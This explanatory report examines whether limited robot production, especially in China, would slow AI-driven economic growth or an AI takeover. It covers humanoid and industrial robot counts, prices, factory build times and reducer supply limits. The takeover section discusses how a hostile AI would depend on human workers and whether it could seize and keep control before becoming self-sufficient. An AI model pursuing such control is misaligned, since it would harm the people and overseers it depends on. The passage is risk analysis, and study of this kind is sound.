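# China's robot manufacturing and the physical limits on AI-driven growth and AI takeover

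## What is the physical bottleneck argument, and why does China's robot industry matter to it?

The physical bottleneck argument is the claim that a lack of robots, workers and industrial capacity would limit what advanced artificial intelligence can do, however good it gets at thinking. AI can already write software, prove theorems and draw up plans for a power station, but people or other machines have to build the station. The argument appears in two largely separate debates. In economics, it is a reason to expect fairly ordinary growth for years after AI overtakes people at desk work. Among people who study AI risk, it is a reason to think that a hostile AI would still need humans for a good while.

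China matters to the physical bottleneck argument because it makes most of the humanoid robots that AI might one day operate. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's estimate that the country shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. The research firm IDC counted far fewer shipments and put China's share at 77.9 percent, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). If China can make robots plentiful, part of the argument fails, though it is unclear how much.

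### The premises

Most of the discussion starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI able to do the cognitive work that people do, at a competitive cost. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses nearly the same definition. A system could meet it without having a single robot to operate. From there the argument goes:

1. AI may soon do most cognitive work.
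2. Growth in physical output needs physical work, and so does holding on to power. Somebody has to mine, build, machine and repair.
3. Robots able to do that work are scarce and slow to multiply.
4. So rapid growth, or an AI takeover, would come slowly even after AGI.

Premise 3 needs some help. A shortage of robots only matters if people can't or won't do the same work under AI's direction.

Some forecasters now think premise 1 will come true very soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. Three months earlier, the member of the group who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that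 AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps four-fifths of the acceleration due to AI itself.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Getting from there to AI that beats experts at everything may depend on data from other fields, and METR's estimate has no bearing on that step. This objection seems right. However, the bottleneck argument is strongest if premise 1 comes true early, because there would be very few capable robots if AGI came in 2027. A later arrival would give robot makers more years to build, and the shortage may have eased by then.

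### Growth

Physical output grows slowly now largely because labour is limited. Binder, who doesn't expect the bottleneck to hold for long, explains that however cheap machines and tools become, nobody can manufacture workers, and an extra factory is no use without staff. So people consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

Machines that could do factory work and build more such machines would remove that limit, because output could go back into making more machine workers. The result would be an industrial explosion, meaning rapid, self-feeding growth of physical output without human labour. The growth version of the bottleneck argument concerns the period before that point, when AGI has made design and planning almost free but the supply of physical labour has barely changed.

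*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) quantifies such a gap. Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills people find effortless, like picking up a cup, can take far more computation to reproduce than skills people find hard. In the paper's example, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 22 percent a year, which is enough to automate a cognitive task after about 11.5 years and a physical task only after about 92. Between those two dates, labour's share of income falls to about half.

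The 80-year gap follows from the model's assumptions. The two dates imply that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing as the cognitive one, and if capacity grows 22 percent a year, a ten-million-fold increase takes 80 years. If capacity doubled every year, it would take 23. Computing also may not be the right thing to measure. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker where Binder works, cites a finding that the largest models for robotic manipulation train on roughly 1 percent of the computing that frontier models in other fields use, and that the real shortage appears to be data. That figure is about training, while the paper's is about running the machines, so the two don't directly contradict each other. The model shows how physical work could hold back growth after cognitive work is automated, but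 it is a poor guide to how long that would last.

### Takeover

An AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control of the world against human wishes. The bottleneck here is that AI systems depend on people. Coefficient Giving points out that causing physical harm today mostly requires people's help, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate. An AI system that turned against the people who maintain its power plants and data centres would cut off its own supplies. In this version of the argument, premise 2 is about survival and control, and output matters only as a means to them.

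Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, accepts that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient, able to maintain and multiply themselves without humans, before they could wipe people out and survive. But she thinks AI systems might plausibly take control, and keep it, while people still did essential physical jobs. So although a shortage of robots is a good reason to doubt that AI could soon outlive humanity, it is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could soon take control.

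### Why factories would lag behind software

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, explains why they expect an industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capabilities that begins once AI can do the work of improving AI.

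It starts later because physical tasks are harder to automate. Physical work covers a far wider range of tasks than AI research does. Office work also produces documents, meeting notes and possibly screen recordings that AI can learn from, while data on physical work is expensive to gather. Tasks done entirely on a computer also avoid many real-world complications.

It runs more slowly partly because robot technology improves more slowly than AI. Davidson and Hadshar reckon that AI chips double in computing per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They guess that robots take one to four years per doubling. Forethought's notes trace most of that range to Goldman Sachs, which had forecast that robot costs would fall 15 to 20 percent a year and later estimated that they had recently fallen 40 percent a year. Robots may improve as fast as chips,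 but gains in chips and algorithms multiply together. On these figures, the cost of running AI halves about every eight months, which is faster than the fastest estimate for robots.

Building robots also takes time. Even with a perfect humanoid design, a company would need years to make a million robots, whereas it could run millions of copies of a powerful AI model as soon as the model was trained. Complex factories also take longer to build than AI systems take to train.

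Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages:

- AI-directed human labour: people do the physical work under step-by-step guidance from AI, which raises how much each of them produces.
- Fully autonomous robot factories: machines replace the people, including in the work of making more machines.
- Nanotechnology: very small machines build a wide range of structures, up to the limits that physics allows.

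AI could help get robot factories running sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI systems could design the robots and manage the people who build them, and that growth in power and chip production would in turn allow more AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI Futures update, goes further in an interview that Rodriguez summarises. He imagines governments or companies converting car factories to make robots, as countries converted factories in wartime, with superintelligent AI in a data centre steering the robots as they weld and build. In his scenario, the AI can already control the robots, and the remaining task is to make enough of them.

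Much of this disagreement is about doubling time, the time that a quantity such as robots or total output takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the first doublings of an automated robot fleet would take between a year and a few years each. If the world starts with 100,000 useful humanoids, which is more than they thought had been built by 2025, reaching 100 million takes about ten doublings. That is ten years if the fleet doubles every year, or five if it doubles every six months. Starting with ten times as many robots saves a little over three doublings, or a little over three years at the yearly rate. Halving the doubling time therefore saves more years than a tenfold head start, so China's present lead in robot numbers matters less than whether its factories can keep multiplying output.

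### The kinds of robot

Humanoid robots get most of the attention but are the rarest kind. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates world output of five types of robot.

| Kind | What it is | Made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | Roughly human shape, usually two arms and either legs or a wheeled base | about 16,000 |
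| Quadruped | Four-legged; used for inspection, security and surveillance | about 81,000 |
| Industrial robot arm | Fixed and jointed; welds, lifts or assembles in a factory | about 570,000 |
| Wheeled robot | Mostly robot vacuum cleaners | about 33 million |
| Drone | Flies; civilian and military | about 16 million |

The argument for humanoids is that they can use equipment designed for people, so workplaces don't need to be rebuilt. Davidson and Hadshar expect many early robots to be humanoid for this reason, but expect other shapes to become dominant later. Binder doubts that machines will use human workstations for long, since a tool attached directly to a robot arm doesn't need a hand to grip it. Counting only humanoids would therefore miss many of the machines an automated economy might use. But counting every robot equally would also be misleading, because a robot arm can't move itself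 to the next job and a robot vacuum would be of little use in building a steelworks.

### Four limits, and the one that China's output loosens

Premise 3 is really several claims in one, and they can fail separately. At least four things could be in short supply.

One is control, meaning AI that can move a robot well enough to do useful work. Binder thinks this has been the main obstacle all along. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. Human-operated remote manipulators could handle radioactive material as early as the late 1940s. If Binder is right, better AI would make existing hardware useful, and the robots already in warehouses and laboratories matter more than they seem to.

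In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, debate whether today's humanoid robots are held back more by their AI or their hardware. Cotra leans towards the AI, while Lee worries more about hands that lack a human sense of touch and motors that wear out after a week. Even a good design needs factories and parts such as reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here* credits China with an advantage in actuators, the units that move a robot's joints, and argues that better AI can't make up for a supply chain that makes a company's robots far more expensive.

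Human labour could also run short, because people build the robots and do whatever the robots can't. Lee expects automation to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and leave the rest to a person on site, such as someone at each mine or someone to climb each telephone pole. But people following instructions from AI could do a lot of physical work before good robots exist, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage.

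Growth also depends on the rest of heavy industry, including electricity, steel, machine tools, mines and chip factories. Even if a million robots were delivered tomorrow, the power grid would still have to be expanded. Binder is optimistic about growth, but in his model of a build-out using American data, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time, and machine tools are scarce at the start.

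China's robot output directly affects the supply of bodies and parts. It doesn't affect premise 1, which is about software, or premise 2, which would be true however many robots existed. Its effect on control is indirect. Coefficient Giving thinks the shortage of training data could ease quickly as more robots go to work, so a country with many robots in use might also train them faster, provided their work produces useful data. For heavy industry, China's ability to build is more relevant than the number of humanoids it makes. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build there if money were no constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries.

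How much it matters to loosen one limit depends on which of the others loosens first. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI research to be automated before the industries that supply AI with chips and power. She thinks the resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than current ones need. The main remaining tasks would be deploying AI in enough places and manufacturing enough actuators. If she is right, controlling robots will fairly suddenly stop being the obstacle, and the capacity to manufacture robot bodies will become much more valuable than it is today.

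Lee thinks self-sufficient AI has less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. He says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. He had in mind cheap, reliable robots that could do useful work despite having clumsy hands. But according to Denain and Rivière, most buyers of humanoids today want them for research or marketing.

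## How many robots does China make now, and what do they cost?

China probably shipped between 20,000 and 30,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. The most widely quoted figure, over 40,000, may be a running total mistaken for six months' output.

### Counting humanoids

Tao and Zhang report that the 40,000 figure and the 97 percent world share both come from an industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100. An earlier report put China's shipments for all of 2025 at about 14,400, or 84.7 percent of the world total. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, warns against comparing the two reports' figures because neither report disclosed its counting method.

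The other counts for the half-year are lower. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a count of over 30,000 by a second Chinese body, the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance. Market research firms counted fewer than that worldwide, with IDC at nearly 25,000, Counterpoint Research (2026) at just over 22,000, and Smart Analytics Global at about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026).

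Company figures fit the lower counts better. Counterpoint attributes about 9,700 of the first-half shipments to AgiBot, the largest maker, and over 7,000 to Unitree, the second largest. AgiBot says it had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), which roughly matches Counterpoint's numbers. If China shipped 40,000 in six months, its other makers must have shipped about 23,000. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) counts over 140 Chinese humanoid makers, so this isn't impossible. But Counterpoint found only a little over 5,000 robots from all the other makers in the world, and the third-largest, Galbot, shipped about 1,100.

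The official number would roughly match the research firms' numbers if it were a running total. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang Jiaqi, 2026) reports that Wei Wei of China's industry ministry told a press conference in October that humanoid production had passed 40,000 "by the end of June". That could mean production in the half-year or production to date. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), IDC counted about 18,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, up 508 percent, which implies about 3,000 in 2024. Adding both years to the 25,000 from the first half of 2026 gives 46,000, and Chinese makers' share of that would be somewhere near 40,000. This is only a guess, because the committee described its own figure as first-half shipments.

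Wei also said that the ministry expected production to exceed 100,000 in 2026. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China is half as high, even after the bank raised it twice this year, from 14,000 to 28,000 and then in June to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). The latest data fit the bank's forecast better. By Counterpoint's count, makers worldwide shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). To reach 100,000, they would have to ship about 62,000 more by the end of December, nearly four times as many as in the third quarter. A total of 50,000 to 60,000 for the year looks much more likely, unless the ministry counts machines that Counterpoint leaves out.

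That would still be more than three times the 2025 total. Epoch AI's estimate of about 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 is near the middle of the range, and IDC's estimate of 18,000 is at the top. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports an estimate of 13,000 from the research firm Omdia, which is near the bottom.

### Why the counts differ

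Little of the disagreement between counts comes from whether they cover robots built, shipped or sold. Unitree's listing prospectus, which Liao quotes, shows that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. The highest figure is less than 10 percent above the lowest.

Outsiders' estimates of a single company's shipments vary much more. CGTN (2026) reported in January that Omdia had put Unitree's 2025 shipments at 4,200, about a quarter below the number in the prospectus. For the first half of 2026, IDC estimates that Unitree shipped roughly 5,000 robots, while Counterpoint estimates over 7,000. Errors of this size could explain why research firms disagree with one another, but they probably can't explain a factor of two.

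There is also no agreed definition of a humanoid. Counterpoint's survey of the humanoid market includes Galbot's S1, a two-armed machine on wheels for heavy loads, which a definition requiring legs would exclude. Size matters more for interpreting the totals. By IDC's count, only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids that AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-sized. At that proportion, 50,000 humanoids across the industry would include about 12,500 full-sized ones. The true proportion may be quite different, since makers specialise, but anyone interested in replacing factory workers should still discount the total heavily. Counterpoint describes small models as the main ones used in entertainment and research. Those uses, together with collecting training data, accounted for more than 60 percent of first-half shipments.

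*Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) uses IDC data to show that Chinese companies made 95 percent of humanoid robots, while Chinese customers bought about 78 percent. The second figure matches the 77.9 percent that TechNode reported from IDC. Others put the Chinese makers' share at 97 percent, so the research firms largely agree that nearly all humanoids now come from Chinese makers.

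Firms may be inflating some of these numbers. In *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that Chinese firms can get subsidies by exaggerating how many robots they buy, and that start-ups like to advertise large orders. The researchers think sales abroad are a better test of Chinese robot makers than sales at home.

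### Industrial robot arms

Arms and similar fixed machines do most of the robotic work in Chinese factories, though humanoids get more press coverage. The main source on these fixed machines is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. Its *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) reports that factories in China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54 percent of the world total. That brought the number at work there to 2,027,000, double the number three years earlier.

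Robot installations in China rose again in 2025, by 20 percent to 354,000, or 59 percent of the world total, according to the federation's 2026 report (Xinhua, *China remains world's largest industrial robot market*, 2026). China installed about nine times as many as the United States, which came second with about 38,500 (Li, *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场*, 2026).

Electronics factories took 96,400 of China's new robots and car makers 78,900. The metal and machinery industry took 78,700, up 44 percent in a year. That sector is the most relevant to an industrial explosion because it makes machines that other factories use. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, notes that installations fell in some industries in 2025, by 92 percent in textiles and by 37 percent in food and beverage plants, where they had risen 86 percent the year before.

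Chinese brands supplied 195,000 of the 354,000 robots, or 55 percent. That share was down from 57 percent in 2024 because foreign suppliers' sales in China grew faster. A decade ago, China imported nearly three-quarters of its robots, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues. In 2024, Chinese companies supplied 59 percent of the robots that electronics factories bought but only 31 percent of those that car makers bought. *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes Chinese makers as leading in cheap and mid-range robots, while foreign firms such as ABB and FANUC still dominate the top of the market.

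Robot arms are also hard to count. MERICS reports that China produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2025. Epoch AI estimates about 570,000 for the whole world, and the IFR counts 603,000 installations worldwide. China can't have made nearly all the world's industrial robots if foreign brands supplied 45 percent of its market, even allowing for the robots that foreign companies build in China. The most likely explanation is that the 556,000 includes simpler machines that the IFR leaves out. The installation figures are therefore a safer guide to how much robotic labour Chinese factories have.

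### What a robot costs

Two of the prices below are averages calculated from totals. According to Liao, UBTECH sold 1,079 full-sized humanoids in 2025 for about 820 million yuan including services, or about 760,000 yuan each. For arms, IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations worldwide at $16.7 billion. Dividing that by the roughly 546,000 robots that factories installed in 2024 gives about $31,000 each. Arms from Chinese brands probably cost less, given their market position. The other two prices come from MERICS. Currency conversions assume about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

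| Robot | Approximate price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Small humanoid (Unitree G1) | 95,000 yuan ($14,000) | A small robot, popular in research and teaching |
| Industrial humanoid | 300,000–500,000 yuan ($45,000–75,000) | A robot for limited tasks such as carrying and sorting, mostly on trial |
| UBTECH full-sized humanoid | 760,000 yuan ($114,000) | A robot with services, which handles, sorts, assembles and inspects parts on trial lines |
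| Industrial robot arm | 205,000 yuan ($31,000), world average | A fixed machine that repeats a narrow task fast and precisely |

Unitree also sells four-legged robots. It earned more from them than from humanoids until 2025, when humanoids brought in over 51 percent of its revenue, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*.

The average humanoid now costs about as much as the average arm. Koetsier reports that IDC's average price for humanoids fell from around $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 a year later, and presents this as robots becoming more affordable. That is doubtful, because the average also depends on the mix of small and full-sized robots, so it can fall without any given robot getting cheaper. IDC's figures for the whole of 2025, about $440 million in revenue from 18,000 robots, work out at only $24,000 each. The average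 therefore seems to have dropped steeply in late 2025 and then risen again, as it would if the mix kept changing.

MERICS compares the G1 with two American humanoids, Tesla's Optimus at about €25,800 and Boston Dynamics' Atlas at €120,000 or more. Part of the price gap comes from size, since Counterpoint classes the G1 as a small robot. It is fairer to compare the cost of making the same product in both countries. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the materials for a robotic arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States.

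Whether these prices are low enough depends on Chinese wages. The brokerage Guotai Securities, cited by MERICS, estimates that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, assuming that a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and the buyer wants to recover the price within two years. Industrial humanoids would have to fall in price by 47 to 68 percent to reach that level, and UBTECH's robots cost nearly five times that much.

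The calculation also assumes that one robot does the work of one person and costs nothing to run. UBTECH's founder says humanoids in Chinese factories work half as fast as people. At that speed, a robot would have to work twice the hours to justify the same price. That might be achievable because robots don't need to sleep, but somebody has to maintain them. The G1 already costs well under 160,000 yuan and hasn't displaced factory workers, so a low price is not enough.

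### A year's humanoids against China's factory workforce

Chinese factories had 166 robots for every 10,000 workers in 2024, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues. Dividing the IFR's stock figure of 2,027,000 robots by that ratio gives about 122 million manufacturing workers.

If the ministry is right and China makes 100,000 humanoids in 2026, that will be one for every 1,220 factory workers, or 0.08 percent of the workforce. The research firms expect a number closer to 50,000, which would be one for every 2,440. Even if all 100,000 were full-sized, matched a person's pace and worked three shifts a day, they would add only about 0.25 percent to China's factory labour. At 100,000 a year, building one humanoid per factory worker would take more than 1,200 years, even if none wore out.

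Industrial robots are far more common than humanoids. Chinese factories had one for every 60 workers at the end of 2024, and in 2025 they installed 354,000, or one more for every 345 workers. Each robot does a much narrower job than a person, so these ratios don't show how many workers they could replace. But for now, China adds several times more robotic labour each year by installing industrial robots than by building humanoids.

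## How fast could robot production grow if demand jumped?

Denain and Rivière, in a study for Epoch AI, estimate that if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, factories could probably be making at least 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. The study considers a demand shock (a sudden, large rise in orders) and assumes that buyers would take almost any number of robots and that money would no longer be a constraint. It estimates production both from how fast it has grown in the past and from the factories and parts that robot makers would need.

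### Growth before and after a shock

Between 2022 and 2025, world production of humanoids doubled about every six months and production of quadrupeds about every ten months. Production took 33 months to double for drones, 42 for wheeled robots and 98, or about eight years, for industrial arms. If the humanoid trend continued, the world would make around 75 million humanoids in 2031.

Denain and Rivière don't trust that number because humanoid production started from a few hundred robots, and early doublings are much easier than later ones. But makers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines, so there may be easy gains left. The quadruped trend looks more reliable. Output grew from a few thousand robots to about 81,000, mostly for practical jobs, while Chinese makers cut prices to less than a tenth of Boston Dynamics' prices.

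The table compares yearly production growth before and after six real shocks to show how much a shock might speed up growth. The last column divides the growth rate after each shock by the rate before it.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
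| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

The study's range for the speed-up, 1.4 to 2.2 times, covers four of the six cases, leaving out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. Leaving out rubber is reasonable, since an industry that starts from almost nothing can grow very fast in percentage terms. Even so, the rubber industry took four years to build, even with wartime funding from the American government.

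Quadruped production, for example, doubles every ten months, so it grows by a factor of 2.3 each year. A speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, which means doubling every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière estimate five to eight months for quadrupeds, and 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones.

For humanoids, they assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when the world would be making about 200,000 a year. After the shock, production would multiply by 3.5 to 5.5 each year instead of 2.5. After three years, it would be 9 to 34 million a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

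Robot production could grow faster or slower than the historical examples suggest. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table, so companies would try harder to make them. But wartime governments could order whole industries to switch products, and most companies today are under no such orders.

### Building the factories

Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory in China would take six to nine months. They base this largely on Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Chinese factories more often take 10 to 12 months, compared with two years or more in most Western countries.

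In the West, converting a car plant is quicker than building a new factory. Ford converted its three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full conversion in America would take six to ten months, about as long as building a new factory in China. Western makers could therefore keep up with Chinese makers until they ran out of suitable plants. Chinese makers would gain little from conversion because they can already build new factories so quickly.

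The number of factories needed is less certain. The study bases its estimate on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American humanoid maker Agility aims to build 10,000 robots a year. To allow for some exaggeration in that target, Denain and Rivière assume a lower rate of about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. Making ten million humanoids a year would then require about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

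RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so this density is 12 to 40 times what the plant has achieved. However, car factories manage about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, and a humanoid is much smaller than a car. *人形机器人商业化提速 国产精密减速器需跨过一致性门槛* (Guo, 2026) also gives some support, reporting that the Chinese robot maker Leju has an automated line that finishes a humanoid about every 30 minutes. Running day and night, one such line would make about 17,500 a year, so making ten million a year would take about 570 lines. That would require many factories, but China already builds car plants on this scale.

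### Why reducers run out first

Most of the parts in a robot are plentiful. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. Batteries, bearings, wiring and motion sensors are also plentiful. Other parts would run short sooner. If robot makers bought every torque sensor and high-resolution encoder (a device that measures a joint's position) now made, they could build about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Current output of planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push, would be enough for 1.5 million, and current output of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million.

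Reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, set the lowest limit on how fast robot production could grow. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 lets a motor running at 3,000 revolutions a minute turn the joint at 30 revolutions a minute, with nearly 100 times the turning force.

There are three main types of reducer. In a planetary reducer, a central gear drives several gears around it inside a toothed ring. In a cycloidal reducer, a disc with a wavy edge rolls around inside a ring of pins. In a strain wave reducer, or harmonic reducer, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, toothed metal cup, bending the cup so that its teeth press against a rigid outer ring. The ring has two more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the motor shifts the cup by only two teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth, the joint turns once for every 100 turns of the motor. Global Times' *China updates standards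 for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) explains that makers of both industrial arms and humanoids use strain wave reducers because they give precise movement in a small space.

| Reducer | Typical joint | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids possible a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thigh | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbow | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
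| Strain wave | Wrist, fingers | about 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year is about 30 times production in 2025. It is optimistic in assuming that humanoid makers get every reducer, since makers of industrial arms would want some too. It also assumes a fairly simple robot. Tesla's latest Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think that hands like these could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more. They add that warehouse work doesn't need such hands, and that better software has let robots do precise work with simple grippers.

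The ceiling is also pessimistic because designers can swap one type of reducer for another. If the types were fully interchangeable, the 17 million reducers that the world makes would be enough for about 770,000 humanoids at 22 each. Some joints need no reducer. *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes a robotic hand from the Chinese company BrainCo with direct-drive joints, in which the motor moves the finger without gears.

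The strain wave figure may also be too high. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems, the leading maker, can produce 3.47 million in 2026, according to a broker's report summarised in CFi.CN's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026). China's two largest suppliers to robot makers, Leaderdrive and Laifual, can make a little over a million more. For the figure to be right, all other makers together would have to produce more than seven million. If the world makes only five million strain wave reducers a year, that would limit humanoid production to about 400,000 a year.

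### Are reducer makers expanding?

Reducer production is easier to expand than chip production because reducers need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and no clean room. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand. With one, they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

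Leaderdrive has postponed a planned expansion from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028, according to Huxiu's *宇树自研减速器，绿的谐波开始准备“Plan B”* (2026). The expansion would add capacity for a million strain wave reducers a year, more than doubling the company's capacity. Huxiu points out that robot makers haven't settled on a standard joint, and that Unitree, a large customer, is developing its own reducers. A lack of money doesn't seem to be the reason for the delay, since Leaderdrive had already raised funds for the project. The company is now spending 100 million yuan on an assembly system that can switch quickly between models, and is also developing planetary reducers and complete joints.

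Laifual is much busier. In the first half of 2026 it shipped about 240,000 strain wave reducers, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and ran at 95 percent of capacity. By the end of July it had orders for over 400,000 more, enough for about nine months of production at full capacity.

The shortage is not general, though. Leaderdrive used only 68 percent of its capacity in 2025, according to another broker's report in CFi.CN's *人形机器人需求爆发 绿的谐波产能扩张抢占万亿空间* (2026). Its profit margin fell in the first half of 2026 while its sales rose, whereas suppliers in a shortage can usually raise their prices. Its growth picked up in the third quarter, when revenue rose 56 percent from a year earlier, according to Leaderdrive's *2026年第三季度报告（更正后）* (2026). The company attributes the increase partly to humanoids and similar robots and partly to added capacity.

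Current expansion plans look small compared with forecasts for 2030. Global Times cites an estimate by China Insights Consultancy that shipments of strain wave reducers for robots in China will rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030. Even if all of those reducers went into humanoids, they would be enough for only about 1.7 million robots. Laifual had 21.4 percent of this market in 2025, according to its share-offering press release, *来福谐波招股进行中* (2026). To keep that share, it would have to ship 4.4 million reducers a year by 2030, but its current expansion will take it to only 800,000.

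Suppliers have reason to be cautious about expanding, because they will be left with idle machines if the demand doesn't come. Harmonic Drive Systems once aimed for 10 billion yen in humanoid sales in the year to March 2027. Investing.com's *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (2025) reports that the company expected orders of 2.5 billion yen in the year to March 2026, and thought they might double or triple the year after. A real jump in demand would remove much of the risk of expanding, so suppliers' current plans are probably a poor guide to what they would do after one.

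Laifual's past growth is more informative. Its monthly capacity rose from 13,400 reducers in January 2023 to 39,600 in December 2025, doubling about every 22 months. To grow 10- to 30-fold between the spring of 2026 and the end of 2030, the industry would have to double every 11 to 17 months. That is faster than Laifual grew, but not implausibly fast for an industry with unlimited orders.

The evidence is weakest for planetary and cycloidal reducers, which set the lowest ceilings in Epoch's table. *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (Liao, 2026) reports that Taiwan's Apex Dynamics calls planetary reducers a key source of growth, but that is little evidence of how fast the world could make more of them.

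Quality problems could also slow production growth. Shi Zhaoyao, who heads China's standards committee for reducers, told Guo that keeping products consistent in large batches is still a major challenge. Small failure rates add up across a humanoid's many joints. If each of 22 joints has a 99 percent chance of lasting a year, the robot has only about an 80 percent chance of finishing the year without a broken joint.

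### The range for the end of 2030

With a shock at the end of 2027, makers would spend much of 2028 building factories, and reducers would start to become more plentiful only after the first year or so. That leaves about two years of full-speed growth. Denain and Rivière therefore settle on a lower range than wartime growth rates alone would suggest. These are yearly rates of production reached by the end of 2030:

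- 1.5 to 3 million humanoids looks clearly achievable.
- 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several rounds of new factories open on time.
- Over 15 million would take unusually good luck, and probably robots with simple hands.

Demand could reach the lowest figures with almost no shock. The broker's report on Leaderdrive forecasts that factories and households in China and the United States will want about two million humanoids in 2030, without assuming a sudden leap in what robots can do. Other forecasters expect much slower growth. The research firm Berg Insight predicts shipments of 26 million humanoids a year by 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). Reaching that level from Epoch's figure for 2025 would mean doubling about every 17 months.

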